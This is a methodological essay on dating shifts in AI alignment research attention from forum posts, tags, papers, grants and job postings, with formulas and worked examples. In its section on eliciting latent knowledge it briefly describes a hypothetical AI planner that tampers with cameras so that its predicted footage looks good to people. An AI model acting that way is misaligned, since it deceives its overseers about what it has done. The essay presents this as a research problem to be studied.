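# Measuring shifts in research focus from forum posts, papers, grant records and job postings

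## Dating a change in a research field's attention

When a research field changes subject, the change shows up in its papers, forum posts, grants and job advertisements, and an analyst with enough of these can try to date it. The example here is the turn of AI alignment research towards deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data that underlies almost all of today's advanced AI. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defines the field as the study of how to ensure that artificial intelligence benefits humans. Much early alignment research made little use of trained networks and dealt with idealised agents, decision theory and logic, a body of work called agent foundations. The questions are how long after deep learning's main results alignment researchers turned to it, and how an analyst could tell.

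Much of the evidence comes from two websites, a preprint server and a funder. LessWrong is a discussion site that opened in 2009. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, attributed much of its value to the technical alignment research that had developed there. The LessWrong team also built the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment work that officially opened on 29 October 2018 (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). It replaced the narrower Agent Foundations Forum, which started in about 2015 according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. arXiv is a server where scientists post preprints of their papers, usually before peer review. Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety work since 2015, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so the records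 list it under two names.

Kirchner and colleagues gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts but only 707 arXiv papers on alignment, so counting papers alone misses much of what the field writes.

### Counts, shares and shifts

An indicator is a countable trace of research attention, such as the posts, papers, grants or job postings on a topic. The count is the number of items on the topic in a given period. The share is that number divided by all items in the same source and period:

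$$s_t = \frac{n_t}{N_t}$$

where $n_t$ is the count for the topic in period $t$ and $N_t$ is the total. A shift is a lasting change in the share of a field's attention that a topic receives. "Lasting" rules out the burst of posts in the week after a famous result, if the topic then falls back to where it was.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI safety papers by subject, puts agent foundations at 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025. Over the same years, robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The field's focus clearly shifted, but these shares don't show whether the number of agent foundations papers fell. The share fell by a factor of about 29, so if the total number of safety papers had grown 29-fold, the number of agent foundations papers would have stayed the same. Two endpoints five years apart also give little indication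 of when the share fell. Yearly shares can be unreliable too, and *Whose Safety?* flags every year with fewer than 50 papers as unstable because a single paper then moves a share by more than two percentage points.

The share of agent foundations also depends a lot on whether the field is taken to include its forum. Kirchner and colleagues used software to group their collection of forum posts and arXiv papers by similarity of text. The largest of the five groups, which they labelled "alignment foundations", had 988 of 3,201 articles, or 31%. This doesn't contradict the 17.6%, because the 31% covers many years at once and comes from a collection made up mostly of forum posts. They also found that theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

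An indicator can also shift without a shift in attention. In the first version of their data, Kirchner and colleagues saw alignment papers on arXiv drop sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept climbing. They suspected that the drop came from how they had collected the papers, which was by extending a 2020 bibliography by hand. When they trained a classifier (a program that decides from a text whether it belongs to a topic) and ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section, the drop disappeared and papers rose about as fast as posts. A reader of the first chart could have wrongly concluded that alignment researchers turned away from arXiv after 2019.

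### The lag and its two ends

A lag is the time from a reference event, or from a change in one series, to the matching change in another. For the turn to deep learning the usual form is

$$\text{lag} = \text{date of shift} - \text{date of reference event}$$

and somebody has to choose both terms. Three results are the obvious candidates for the event.

The earliest is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with five guesses per picture. In the ImageNet (2012) results, the winning team, SuperVision, had an error rate of 15.3% with a deep neural network, while the runner-up's best entry, which used older methods, had 26.2%. According to the ImageNet timetable, participants received preliminary results on 8 October, met at a workshop on 12 October and saw the full results on 13 October. An analyst can pick any of those days without affecting the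 result.

AlphaGo is harder to date. DeepMind's Go-playing program, built with deep networks, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. The public learned of the match on 27 January 2016, when Google announced it in *AlphaGo*, alongside a paper in *Nature*. The match most people remember, a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, took place in March 2016, and Hassabis (2016) reported the result in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. These dates span at most five months, but in a yearly series the event falls in 2015 or 2016 depending on which date is used. January 2016 is the earliest sensible date for studying how outsiders responded, though DeepMind's own staff could respond sooner.

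The third is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that it could attempt new tasks from a few examples in its input, without further training. They posted the paper in May 2020, but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of AI progress, dates the model's unveiling to July.

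To see how much the choice matters, fix the shift at an arbitrary date, say January 2021, and vary only the event:

| Reference event | Date chosen | Lag to January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet result | October 2012 | 8 years 3 months |
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | October 2015 | 5 years 3 months |
| AlphaGo result made public | January 2016 | 5 years |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4 years 10 months |
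| GPT-3 paper | May 2020 | 8 months |
| GPT-3 unveiling, per the AI Index | July 2020 | 6 months |

The same shift can give a lag of eight years, which sounds like neglect, or eight months, which sounds prompt, depending on the event it is measured from. Choosing that event means judging when the evidence was good enough that alignment researchers ought to have changed focus. Someone who thinks the ImageNet result already showed where AI was heading will measure from 2012. Someone who thinks alignment researchers had little to study until a network could handle open-ended language will measure from GPT-3 in 2020. If the share of deep learning work had started rising in 2018, the lag from GPT-3 would be negative, and GPT-3 couldn't have set off the rise, though it may have sped it up.

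The date of a shift also depends on how the analyst defines it. It can be the first year of a sustained rise, the year in which the new topic overtakes the old one, or a change point estimated by a statistical procedure. In a slow transition, these dates may be years apart.

### From an idea to a record

Even with the method settled, different indicators register the same change at different times, as the idea of "eliciting latent knowledge" from alignment research shows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions would work by tampering with the cameras. The prediction model may in some sense "know" this, and the problem is how to get that knowledge out of it. The three wrote the report for the Alignment Research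 Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Paul Christiano founded and announced in April 2021 (EA Forum, *Alignment Research Center*).

The idea began in undated conversations. In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thanks four people for "helpful discussions and comments" but doesn't say when they talked. Kirchner and colleagues list semi-public notes and instant messages among the field's ordinary channels, and hardly any of this material reaches a dataset. ARC also describes the problem as closely related to an older one, "ontology identification", so a search for the new phrase would miss earlier work on much the same problem.

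The forum post, published on 14 December 2021 at 20:09 UTC, is the first record with a precise date. The writing was done earlier, and the report itself gives only the month. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also posted a job advertisement that day. In *ARC is hiring!*, the organisation, which then had two research staff, sought one or two more and promised to start reading applications on 3 January 2022. The date of an advertisement therefore marks an intention to hire, and anyone hired starts weeks or months later. ARC advertised again in June 2023, and *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* still used the 2021 report to explain the team's work. A count of job postings on the topic would include this second advertisement, eighteen months after the first, even though it didn't reflect a new idea.

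Open Philanthropy then recommended $265,000 for ARC in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* lists a second grant of $1,250,000 over two years, awarded in November 2022. Both were for general support. Neither description mentions latent knowledge, so a search of grant texts for the idea would miss both grants, even though they paid the people working on it.

An award date also comes late in a funder's deliberations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months, and conditional approval often takes another week or two. In 2024, the median wait from approval to payment ranged from 22 days for American non-profits to 76 days for universities outside the United States. The total is roughly two to six months from the start of an investigation to payment, and longer for complex or multi-year grants. Coefficient Giving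 typically adds a grant to its database within a few months of making it, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, though it sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first.

Preprints and published papers come last in the textbook order, but ARC skipped this step and released its report as a Google document, which a count of arXiv papers would miss. Others did the experimental work. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project, for example, studied the problem in trained models and credits ARC with having identified it "a few years ago". An analyst who counted only experimental papers would date the idea from later work like this.

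Where a preprint exists, it has at least two dates. arXiv records when the author submitted the paper, but the identifier takes its month from the first public announcement, and arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions* notes that nobody can back-date it. The gap is usually a day or two, but sometimes several weeks when moderators hold a paper back. This hardly matters in yearly data except around New Year. Conference papers are harder to date. OpenReview, a platform that many machine learning conferences use for peer review, keeps separate dates for acceptance, public release and the latest modification. *How do I locate the date a submission is made public?* explains that OpenReview's "publication date" is the date on which the venue marked the paper as accepted. Readers may have had the preprint for months by then.

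This idea appeared first in conversation, then in a post and an advertisement together, then in a grant. The order could easily have been different. A university group may win a grant, hire with it, put out a preprint and only then write a forum post explaining the preprint. A company may advertise for a team whose work it hasn't disclosed. The gap between two indicators therefore reflects the habits of the people who produce them as well as how the idea spread. If a field changes its habits, for instance by posting less and publishing more, the gap will change too.

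### Four meanings of "focus"

Some of the disagreement between indicators comes from different meanings of "focus" rather than from timing. The word can mean what researchers discuss, what they work on, what funders and employers pay for, or what researchers believe matters, and these can change independently.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's language, found a five-fold spike in safety vocabulary on the company's website in 2023–2024. On the website, safety was the central term connecting related concerns. In the company's publications, it linked specialised subfields such as risk management and reliability but was not central to any of them. A count of web pages would date a surge of discussion to 2023, but it would be a mistake to read that as the date when the research changed.

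Forum posts are mainly evidence of what a field discusses, though a post on the Alignment Forum is often the research itself, so posts there are also partial evidence of what people work on. Papers are evidence of work that somebody finished and chose to publish. Co-authorship and staff counts show who works with whom and where. Grants show what funders pay for, but a general support grant funds an organisation without specifying a topic. Job advertisements are partly evidence of funding and partly evidence of work, since they describe what an employer hopes somebody will do.

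Belief is the hardest to reach, and I don't think any count gets there alone.

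## Counting forum posts by keyword and tag

Forum posts are the easiest of these records to count. LessWrong and the EA Forum (the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) show each post's date, author and score, and people can add topic labels, called tags. An analyst downloads the posts, removes those that don't belong, selects those on the topic, and divides the number in each month by that month's total. Each step involves a choice, and some choices can make a topic appear to be growing when it isn't.

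### Getting and filtering the posts

The most direct way to collect posts is to use a script to request them in bulk through each site's programming interface. *lesswrong 260509*, a public dataset from 2026, came from LessWrong's interface and holds 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, has archive pages that list posts by period with their authors, dates, scores and comment counts. Brooks scraped every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and 2025 to test AI tools for analysing discussion.

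These collections include only what visitors can see, not everything people submitted. The 2026 dataset omits drafts, unlisted posts, posts that moderators hadn't approved, and "shortform", LessWrong's name for brief informal notes. Leaving out unapproved posts particularly affects counts of AI posts, because moderators reject many submissions in which a chatbot seems to be playing a newly conscious AI. Raemon described a stream of these submissions in *Raemon's Shortform*, and found in a quick check that chatbots always suggested LessWrong as a place to publish. If moderators relaxed their standards, the count of AI posts would rise sharply.

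Small choices in cleaning the data can also change the counts. In 2018, a volunteer's charts of LessWrong activity didn't quite match those of the LessWrong team, which left out spam and grouped posts by month instead of by week. Someone who downloaded the EA Forum in 2023 found a post dated 1972. Since every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post, adding the two sites' totals counts the Alignment Forum posts twice.

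Counting posts and counting comments can produce different rankings of topics. On the EA Forum in 2023, AI safety was the most common topic by number of posts but only third by number of comments, behind two topics about the effective altruism community itself, which was debating several scandals that year. In 2018 a longtime LessWrong reader remarked that alignment posts were getting far fewer comments than decision theory posts once had, even though more people seemed to be working on alignment. A comment count would therefore have made the older theoretical topics look more active than the number of people working on them would suggest. Bots can also inflate comment counts. An automated account that summarises posts was among the EA Forum accounts whose activity rose most in the second half of 2023.

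Many analysts then drop posts with low karma, the score that readers' votes give a post. This is a reasonable way to remove junk, but a point of karma means less than it used to. On the old LessWrong, each upvote was worth one point. After the site's relaunch, a regular upvote from most longtime users was worth two, and strong upvotes raised the average to three or four. In *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (July 2020), a team member explained that nobody had yet recalculated the old votes and estimated that 25 points before the relaunch equaled roughly 50 after it. A fixed threshold of 25 is therefore stricter for posts from 2010 than for posts from 2020.

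Even if karma inflation lifts all topics equally, it can change a topic's share of the posts above a fixed threshold, because topics differ in their spread of scores. When the LessWrong team counted AI posts in 2022, a higher threshold gave AI a larger percentage. If AI posts also scored above average in earlier years, a fixed threshold would overstate AI's early share relative to its later one and make the rise look smaller. It's safer to keep, say, the top half of each year's posts by karma, or to run the series at several thresholds and see whether the date of the shift changes.

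### Keywords and a changing vocabulary

A keyword count is the number of texts that contain a chosen word or phrase. It needs no human labelling and applies the same rule to posts from 2010 and 2022, but the words people use changed between those years.

Two quantities describe how well a search works. Recall, $R$, is the fraction of posts on the topic that the search finds. Precision, $P$, is the fraction of the posts it finds that really are on the topic. If there are $n$ posts on the topic, the search finds $nR$ of them along with some false matches, for a total of $nR/P$. Dividing by all posts gives

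$$s_{\text{measured}} = s_{\text{true}} \times \frac{R}{P}$$

A search with poor precision and recall can still date a shift correctly if both stay constant, because the measured share is then off by a constant factor and the rise starts in the right month. But suppose the true share stays at 20% for ten years and precision stays at 0.8, while recall climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 because a new phrase for the topic catches on. The measured share doubles from 10% to 20%, even though interest hasn't changed.

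Alignment research has had several names. The AI Alignment Forum's page for its AI tag lists "Friendly AI", "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment" as common terms. "Friendly AI" is the oldest, and a search for "alignment" misses early posts that use only that name. "Alignment" has also shifted in meaning. Some researchers use it for the whole problem of getting good outcomes from advanced AI, while Paul Christiano and others have used it for the narrower problem of getting an AI to try to produce them. Between 2021 and 2023, LessWrong's list of topics included "Paperclip Maximizer" and "Transparency / Interpretability". By 2026 these had become "Squiggle Maximizer" and "Interpretability (ML & AI)". Renamed tags keep their posts, but a keyword search must include both the old and new names.

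"Deep learning" is an especially awkward search term. Once nearly every leading AI system used deep learning, writers had little reason to mention it, and a post about a language model's behaviour may never contain the phrase. Recall therefore falls as the field shifts to deep learning, and the count can level off or drop while attention is still growing. Adding "GPT" and "language model" to the search helps but introduces another bias. "GPT" can't match anything written before OpenAI named its first GPT model in 2018, so part of any rise after that comes from the introduction of the term.

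Passing mentions lower precision, because an essay on productivity that mentions AI safety once counts the same as a research post. These mentions probably multiply after a famous result, which lowers precision further and inflates the measured share during the period the analyst wants to study. Human taggers can apply a stricter rule. Under draft guidance for the EA Forum, a tagged post should discuss the topic substantively, which roughly means that the topic is the main subject of at least one paragraph. A program can approximate this rule by requiring several matches or a match in the title. To check whether that works, someone has to read a random sample of matched and unmatched posts from each year and estimate $R$ and $P$ for that year. This is tedious, but without it nobody can tell a change in wording from a change in focus.

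### How old posts got their tags

Tags avoid the vocabulary problem because a person (or, more recently, a program) decides what a post is about, regardless of the words it uses. But for much of LessWrong's history, posts were tagged long after they were published.

LessWrong introduced its present tags in 2020, when the site was eleven years old. Its *Wiki/Tagging* page lists the dates of the main steps. On 21 March the team announced a single tag, for Covid-19, so that readers could filter out pandemic posts. The team launched tagging generally on 22 April, let users create their own tags from 9 July, and called for volunteers to tag the archive on 28 July. By 22 August, according to *Tagging progress at 100*, every post above 25 karma had at least one tag.

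An AI tag on a post from 2012 therefore records what somebody thought of the post in 2020 or later. Taggers in 2020 knew which ideas had turned out to matter, so they could attach "Machine Learning" to an old post whose first readers saw its remarks on neural networks as an aside. This could make early interest look stronger than it was. For months before 2020, a chart of tags by publication date shows how later readers classified the posts, not what people noticed at the time.

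Tag counts can also drift because users vote on tags. According to the *Tagging FAQ*, any user can apply a tag to any post, which counts as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote for or against it, with more weight if they have more karma, and the post has the tag as long as the total is positive. The LessWrong team can override the result. Two analysts who download posts from the same years at different times can therefore get different tag counts, so the method section should include the download date.

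Gaps in coverage have the opposite effect to hindsight, and I suspect they matter more. According to the FAQ, taggers should treat a tag as a curated list, use their judgement about weak posts and posts that barely touch the topic, and almost never tag event announcements. They also needn't worry about putting core tags on old posts, since specific tags are more useful there. But an analyst of the whole site would want the core tags, which are the six broad ones (AI, Rationality, World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community).

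In the summer of 2020, the volunteers' progress bar counted a post as done once it had a single tag. One volunteer worried that nobody would return to add a post's remaining tags. An old essay on both AI and rationality might still have only the Rationality tag. The tagging target also excluded posts under 25 karma, and a reader pointed out that some of the old site's busiest discussions may have fallen below that threshold.

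A missing tag is therefore ambiguous. According to a comment under *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, the April 2020 launch post, old posts mostly lack a tag because nobody has considered whether it applies. In January 2023 the team still had no good way to distinguish "considered and rejected" from "never considered". Recall in the formula above is lower for early posts, and that alone makes a topic's share seem to grow.

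Since January 2023, a language model has applied the core tags to new posts, because human taggers often took hours and readers' filters didn't work in the meantime. Moderators also try to make sure that almost every post has at least one core tag. The switch to a language model came about two months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI posts would probably have increased anyway, so both events could have contributed to any jump in AI-tagged posts in early 2023.

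Tag definitions have changed too. The text for LessWrong's AI tag once described what the site's AI discussion was mainly for. Editors replaced this with a definition of alignment and added dozens of subtopics. In October 2022 one person renamed the tag and another changed it back the same day. The current text covers almost anything about understanding AI and its effects on civilisation. *[Site Meta] Quick Guide to Tagging* asks taggers to check the description and some example posts first, but according to the FAQ, many people don't, and tags drift from their intended use as a result.

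LessWrong's "AI Alignment" tag can mislead anyone who chooses tags by name from a list. The tag existed in April 2020, when commenters discussed which posts belonged in it. Later a user asked *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?* One answer was that the AI tag is the alignment tag. Another was that no tag covers all of alignment and nothing else, though about 12 of the 15 posts with the highest relevance scores under "AI" were on alignment. By August 2026 LessWrong again had an "AI Alignment" tag, with eight posts, compared with 20,017 under the AI tag.

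### The surge of 2022

*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by the LessWrong team, is the clearest published count of posts on the site. It plots the number of posts under each core tag per month, including every post with zero karma or more. During 2021 no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose steeply while the numbers for most other topics stayed level, so those topics' shares fell even though people weren't writing less about them.

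The post suggests several causes for the surge. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, published a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances, and followed it with a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out at about the same time. Programmes that recruit and train alignment researchers had also begun to produce people who worked on the problem full time. The monthly count can't separate the effects of these causes. It shows when writing about AI of every kind surged, but not when the field turned to deep learning, because the AI tag covers agent foundations, policy and forecasts as well as work on trained networks.

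The team responded to the AI surge by commissioning a writer to turn a rationality handbook into a series of posts, which came out over a month. The Rationality count for 2022 therefore includes posts prompted by the surge. In January 2023 the team changed the front page so that, for everyone who hadn't set their own filters, posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling ranked as if they had ten extra points of karma. This left the tags unchanged but affected which posts people saw and could vote on, so a series with a karma threshold is slightly less comparable across that date. The tags also missed some AI content. One reader who had hidden the AI tag completely still came across AI in untagged posts and passing references.

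The denominator needs as much care as the AI count. Covid-19 posts had grown to half of all new posts by mid-March 2020. If AI made up 20% of the other posts, its share of all posts would have been 10%, and would have returned to 20% as the pandemic posts died away. The GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, so a chart could show AI's share doubling around that time even if the number of AI posts hadn't increased.

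By August 2026, LessWrong had 20,017 posts tagged AI, 8,043 tagged World Modeling, 5,966 tagged Rationality, 4,742 tagged Practical, 4,072 tagged World Optimization and 2,881 tagged Community. The AI total is about 44% of the 45,933 posts in the public dataset, but the dataset is a few months older than the tag totals, so AI's true share is probably a little lower. This share is an average over about seventeen years, so if AI's share before 2022 was generally no higher than in 2021, its share since then must have been well above 44%.

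For the turn to deep learning, an analyst needs narrower tags, and there are many to choose from:

| Mostly theoretical | Posts | Mostly about trained models | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 590 | Interpretability (ML & AI) | 1,493 |
| Agent Foundations | 345 | Language Models (LLMs) | 1,240 |
| Embedded Agency | 150 | AI Control | 771 |
| Logical Uncertainty | 84 | Machine Learning (ML) | 674 |
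| Infra-Bayesianism | 74 | GPT | 473 |
| Logical Induction | 48 | Reinforcement learning | 249 |
| | | Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) | 211 |

A post can have several tags, so adding up each column can count the same post more than once. The number of distinct posts in a group is at least the size of its largest tag and at most the sum of all its tags. The theoretical group therefore has between 590 and 1,291 posts and the trained-model group between 1,493 and 5,111, so the second could be anywhere from 1.2 to nearly nine times as large as the first. Finding the actual ratio requires the list of posts under each tag, with each post counted once. Even then the grouping is debatable, since many decision theory posts have nothing to do with AI.

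### Tag counts on the EA Forum

The EA Forum introduced tags on 1 June 2020. In *Forum update*, Gertler (2020) explained that only moderators could create them at first, to avoid separate tags for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "AI risk", but the forum ended up with all three. As on LessWrong, many old posts had no tags or lacked the ones that people had created since, according to a comment under *The EA Forum editing festival has begun*. Editors revised the tag definitions here as well. The description on the EA Forum's *AI alignment* page once explicitly included debate about whether alignment was worthwhile or achievable, but a later version describes only the research.

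One user downloaded the forum's posts in July 2023 and analysed those from September 2014 to June 2023. AI safety's share of posts began to rise around autumn 2021, and by mid-2023 it was higher than any single topic's share had been before. Global health's share had slowly risen too, so the data didn't support the common story that AI had displaced global health in the movement, which the analyst was sceptical of.

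Two topics' shares of posts could both rise because posts had more tags. The average went from 1.6 tags per post in September 2014 to 3.9 in June 2023, which the analyst flagged as a possible confounder. This increase would have raised a typical topic's share even if people had written the same things. Dividing by the total number of tags instead of posts removes this effect, but a topic's share then shrinks whenever taggers add unrelated tags.

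In the same analysis, "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022 and then "AI safety" took its place, though the analyst didn't know why. A change in labelling habits seems the most likely cause. Counting either tag alone would show a sharp shift in 2022, while counting posts with at least one of the two might show only steady growth.

Another user sorted the forum's tags into broad categories and compared yearly totals. This gave nearly the opposite impression, that the mix of topics had hardly changed since about 2016, though AI seemed to be rising. The user warned that one post could fall into several categories. Commenters objected that nuclear war and biosecurity, counted under "catastrophic risks", could just as well have been counted under long-term risks, which would have changed the relative sizes considerably. They also pointed out that most AI posts go to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so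 the EA Forum data could miss a change in interest there. Broad categories and yearly totals also make a recent rise in one topic hard to see.

The first analyst later looked more closely at 2023, when AI safety became the most common topic in March and stayed there. GPT-4 was released that month, and an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. The analyst thought both had contributed. But the tags that AI safety overtook were about the effective altruism community, and they had been unusually common after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded much of the movement. If a shift is dated to the month when one topic overtakes another, the date also depends on how common the other topic is.

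I wouldn't read much into the apparent lag of about half a year between autumn 2021 on one forum and April 2022 on the other. The first date comes from a smoothed share of posts under one tag, and the second comes from a raw monthly count under a much broader tag.

### When people sort the same posts differently

Tags and hand-sorted samples both depend on someone's judgment of what a post is about, and people can differ a lot. In a LessWrong discussion of how much the site covers AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that steer AI), one participant listed posts with the AI tag and judged 34% clearly relevant to governance and another 12% "maybe" relevant. A second participant, judging the same list by title, counted 12% as relevant, or 15% with the maybes.

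The two participants used different criteria. The first had included every post at all relevant to policy, even if policy wasn't its main subject, and knew that one prolific writer's news round-ups nearly always discuss it. The second had looked for posts about policy without opening them. Neither was careless, and the first readily agreed that the classification wasn't obvious.

The percentages imply a list of about 33 posts, with roughly 11 marked "yes" by the first person and 4 by the second. Suppose, generously, that the second person's 4 were all among the first person's 11. The two would then agree on 26 posts out of 33, or 79%. That sounds decent, but most posts aren't about governance on anybody's view, so two people would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

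$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people had assigned their "yes" labels at random. In the best case, which these numbers describe, $p_e$ is about 0.63 and kappa is about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

When dating a shift, the size of the disagreement matters less than who sorted which years. Either participant could have produced a usable series by sorting every year in the same way. If the second had sorted the posts from 2019 and the first those from 2022, governance would have seemed to triple. Each person should therefore sort posts from all years, in shuffled order and preferably with the dates hidden, and two people should sort at least some of the same posts. On LessWrong, by contrast, volunteers tagged the old posts in one burst, and later posts were tagged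 by whoever was around, then by a language model.

### A few busy authors

Activity on these forums is very uneven. In the 2023 data for the EA Forum, most users posted or commented only a few times, while a small number did so very often. EA Japan posted more than any other account that year, and "Effective altruism in Japanese" was among the topics that rose most from the first half of the year to the second. A chart of that tag would appear to show a surge of interest, but the most likely explanation is that one account was uploading translations.

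A research topic's share of posts can jump when one person publishes a long series. Suppose a forum has 100 posts in a month, 20 of them on interpretability by 18 different people. The next month is identical except that a nineteenth person publishes a twelve-part introduction to interpretability. The topic's share rises from 20% to almost 29% (32 of 112 posts), while the number of authors rises only from 18 to 19.

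Counting distinct authors alongside posts catches this. So does a share in which everyone has equal weight:

$$s_t^{\text{author}} = \frac{1}{A_t}\sum_{a=1}^{A_t}\frac{n_{a,t}}{N_{a,t}}$$

where $A_t$ is the number of people who posted in month $t$, $N_{a,t}$ is how many posts person $a$ wrote that month, and $n_{a,t}$ is how many of those were on the topic. Someone who writes twelve posts on interpretability and nothing else adds as much as someone who writes one. A quicker check is to remove the ten most prolific authors and see whether the date of the shift survives.

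Author counts need cleaning too. When a volunteer listed LessWrong's 100 most prolific authors in 2018, one author pointed out that he appeared twice, under an old account and a new one. Several people may also share an organisation's account. The 2014–2023 analysis of the EA Forum recorded only the first author of each post, so it didn't count co-authors.

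## Counting papers with arXiv categories, bibliographies and classifiers

Papers have a more standard format than forum posts, with a title, an abstract and a list of authors, but nobody has gone through arXiv and labelled the alignment papers, so an analyst has to pick them out from the rest of AI research. Published counts of safety papers up to 2022 range from 67 to about 30,000, mostly because analysts selected papers in different ways.

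### What an arXiv category records

arXiv divides computer science into 40 categories, and none of them is for alignment. The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, which publishes statistics on AI research, found no single AI safety category in any leading repository. Authors choose one or more categories for each paper and volunteer subject editors check the choice, as Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham explain in *Identifying AI Research* (2023). One category is the paper's primary one, and any others are called cross-lists.

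The arXiv categories that matter most here are cs.AI, cs.LG and cs.CY. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* says that cs.AI covers artificial intelligence except for machine learning, vision, robotics, language and multi-agent systems, which have their own categories. It includes subjects such as expert systems, theorem proving and planning. cs.LG covers machine learning, including robustness, explanation and fairness, and cs.CY covers the social effects of computers, along with ethics and policy. By these descriptions, a paper on the logic of idealised agents belongs in cs.AI, a paper on interpreting a neural network in cs.LG and a paper on AI governance in cs.CY. If authors followed them strictly, an analyst who looked for alignment papers only in cs.AI would miss much of the field's work once it turned to deep learning.

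Authors don't follow arXiv's categories strictly, and their habits have changed. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that topics typical of cs.AI were mostly about symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, and were becoming less common on arXiv relative to other topics. The cs.AI category has since grown rapidly. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, retrieved 12,520 cs.AI papers for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. Contaldi (2026) estimated that between January 2022 and November 2025 cs.AI grew by 47% a year, compared with 18% for cs.LG and 24% for computer science as a whole.

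These figures include cross-lists, which probably account for most of cs.AI. Maganur and Kejriwal found 21,847 papers listed in cs.AI in 2023, but in one collection of AI preprints from that year, only 2,629 papers had cs.AI as their primary category, while 13,480 had cs.LG. One paper in Maganur and Kejriwal's dataset, on socially responsible algorithms, has cs.CY as its primary category and cs.AI as a cross-list. Some of the boom may therefore come from authors adding cs.AI to papers they would once have listed only under cs.LG or cs.CL, the category for language.

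The choice of category also affects the denominator. If the number of alignment papers grew by 30% a year for three years while cs.LG and cs.AI grew at Contaldi's rates, alignment's share would rise by 35% measured against cs.LG but fall by 30% measured against cs.AI.

Analysts have still used cs.AI to study changes in technique. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), published in MIT Technology Review, tracked the words in every abstract in arXiv's artificial intelligence section up to 18 November 2018. This is a sensible way to see what cs.AI authors wrote about, but using it to date AI's turn to machine learning depends heavily on papers cross-listed from other categories, because cs.AI officially excludes machine learning.

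cs.CY has a different problem. According to *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), 49.2% of its papers are reviews, compared with 5.7% in machine learning, so arXiv's restriction on computer science reviews could cut the count of governance papers without any loss of interest in governance.

Searching the text instead brings back the vocabulary problem. For *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an essay for a forecasting contest, BellardiaLemonus searched arXiv for the exact phrase "AI Safety" and got 67 results for 2000 to 2022. Only 5 of them (7%) also contained "Deep Learning". The same search on Google Scholar gave 265 results, of which 149 (56%) contained "Deep Learning". The shares differ most likely because Google Scholar searches the full text of many papers, while arXiv's ordinary search covers little beyond titles and abstracts. The choice of search engine therefore affects whether deep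 learning looks marginal to AI safety or already in the majority. Adding "interpretability" and "explainability" to the arXiv search gave 560 papers in one year, from January 2021 to January 2022.

### A bibliography chosen by hand

A curated bibliography avoids both problems because people read the papers and decide which ones to include. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released in December 2020, lists about 930 works on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

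They selected papers mainly by why they were written. A paper had to be directly motivated by the problem of making transformative AI go well and say something substantive about it, though it didn't need to mention transformative AI. They left out papers that somebody would probably have written anyway. This test stops the thousands of papers on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) from dominating the list, and it admits papers whose authors avoided speculative language for the sake of appearances. Two careful people could disagree about what to include, since motives are hard to infer from a paper. Papers on self-driving cars were generally excluded, and papers on decision theory for advanced AI were generally included.

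Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of formally written research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This came to about 360 items. Their coverage of everything else was patchy. For instance, their database had 106 posts from the Alignment Forum, while Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 from the same forum fifteen months later.

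The dating rule can distort a series too. A preprint keeps the date it first appeared until a journal or conference publishes it, and then takes the publication date. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available by 2017, therefore counts towards 2020.

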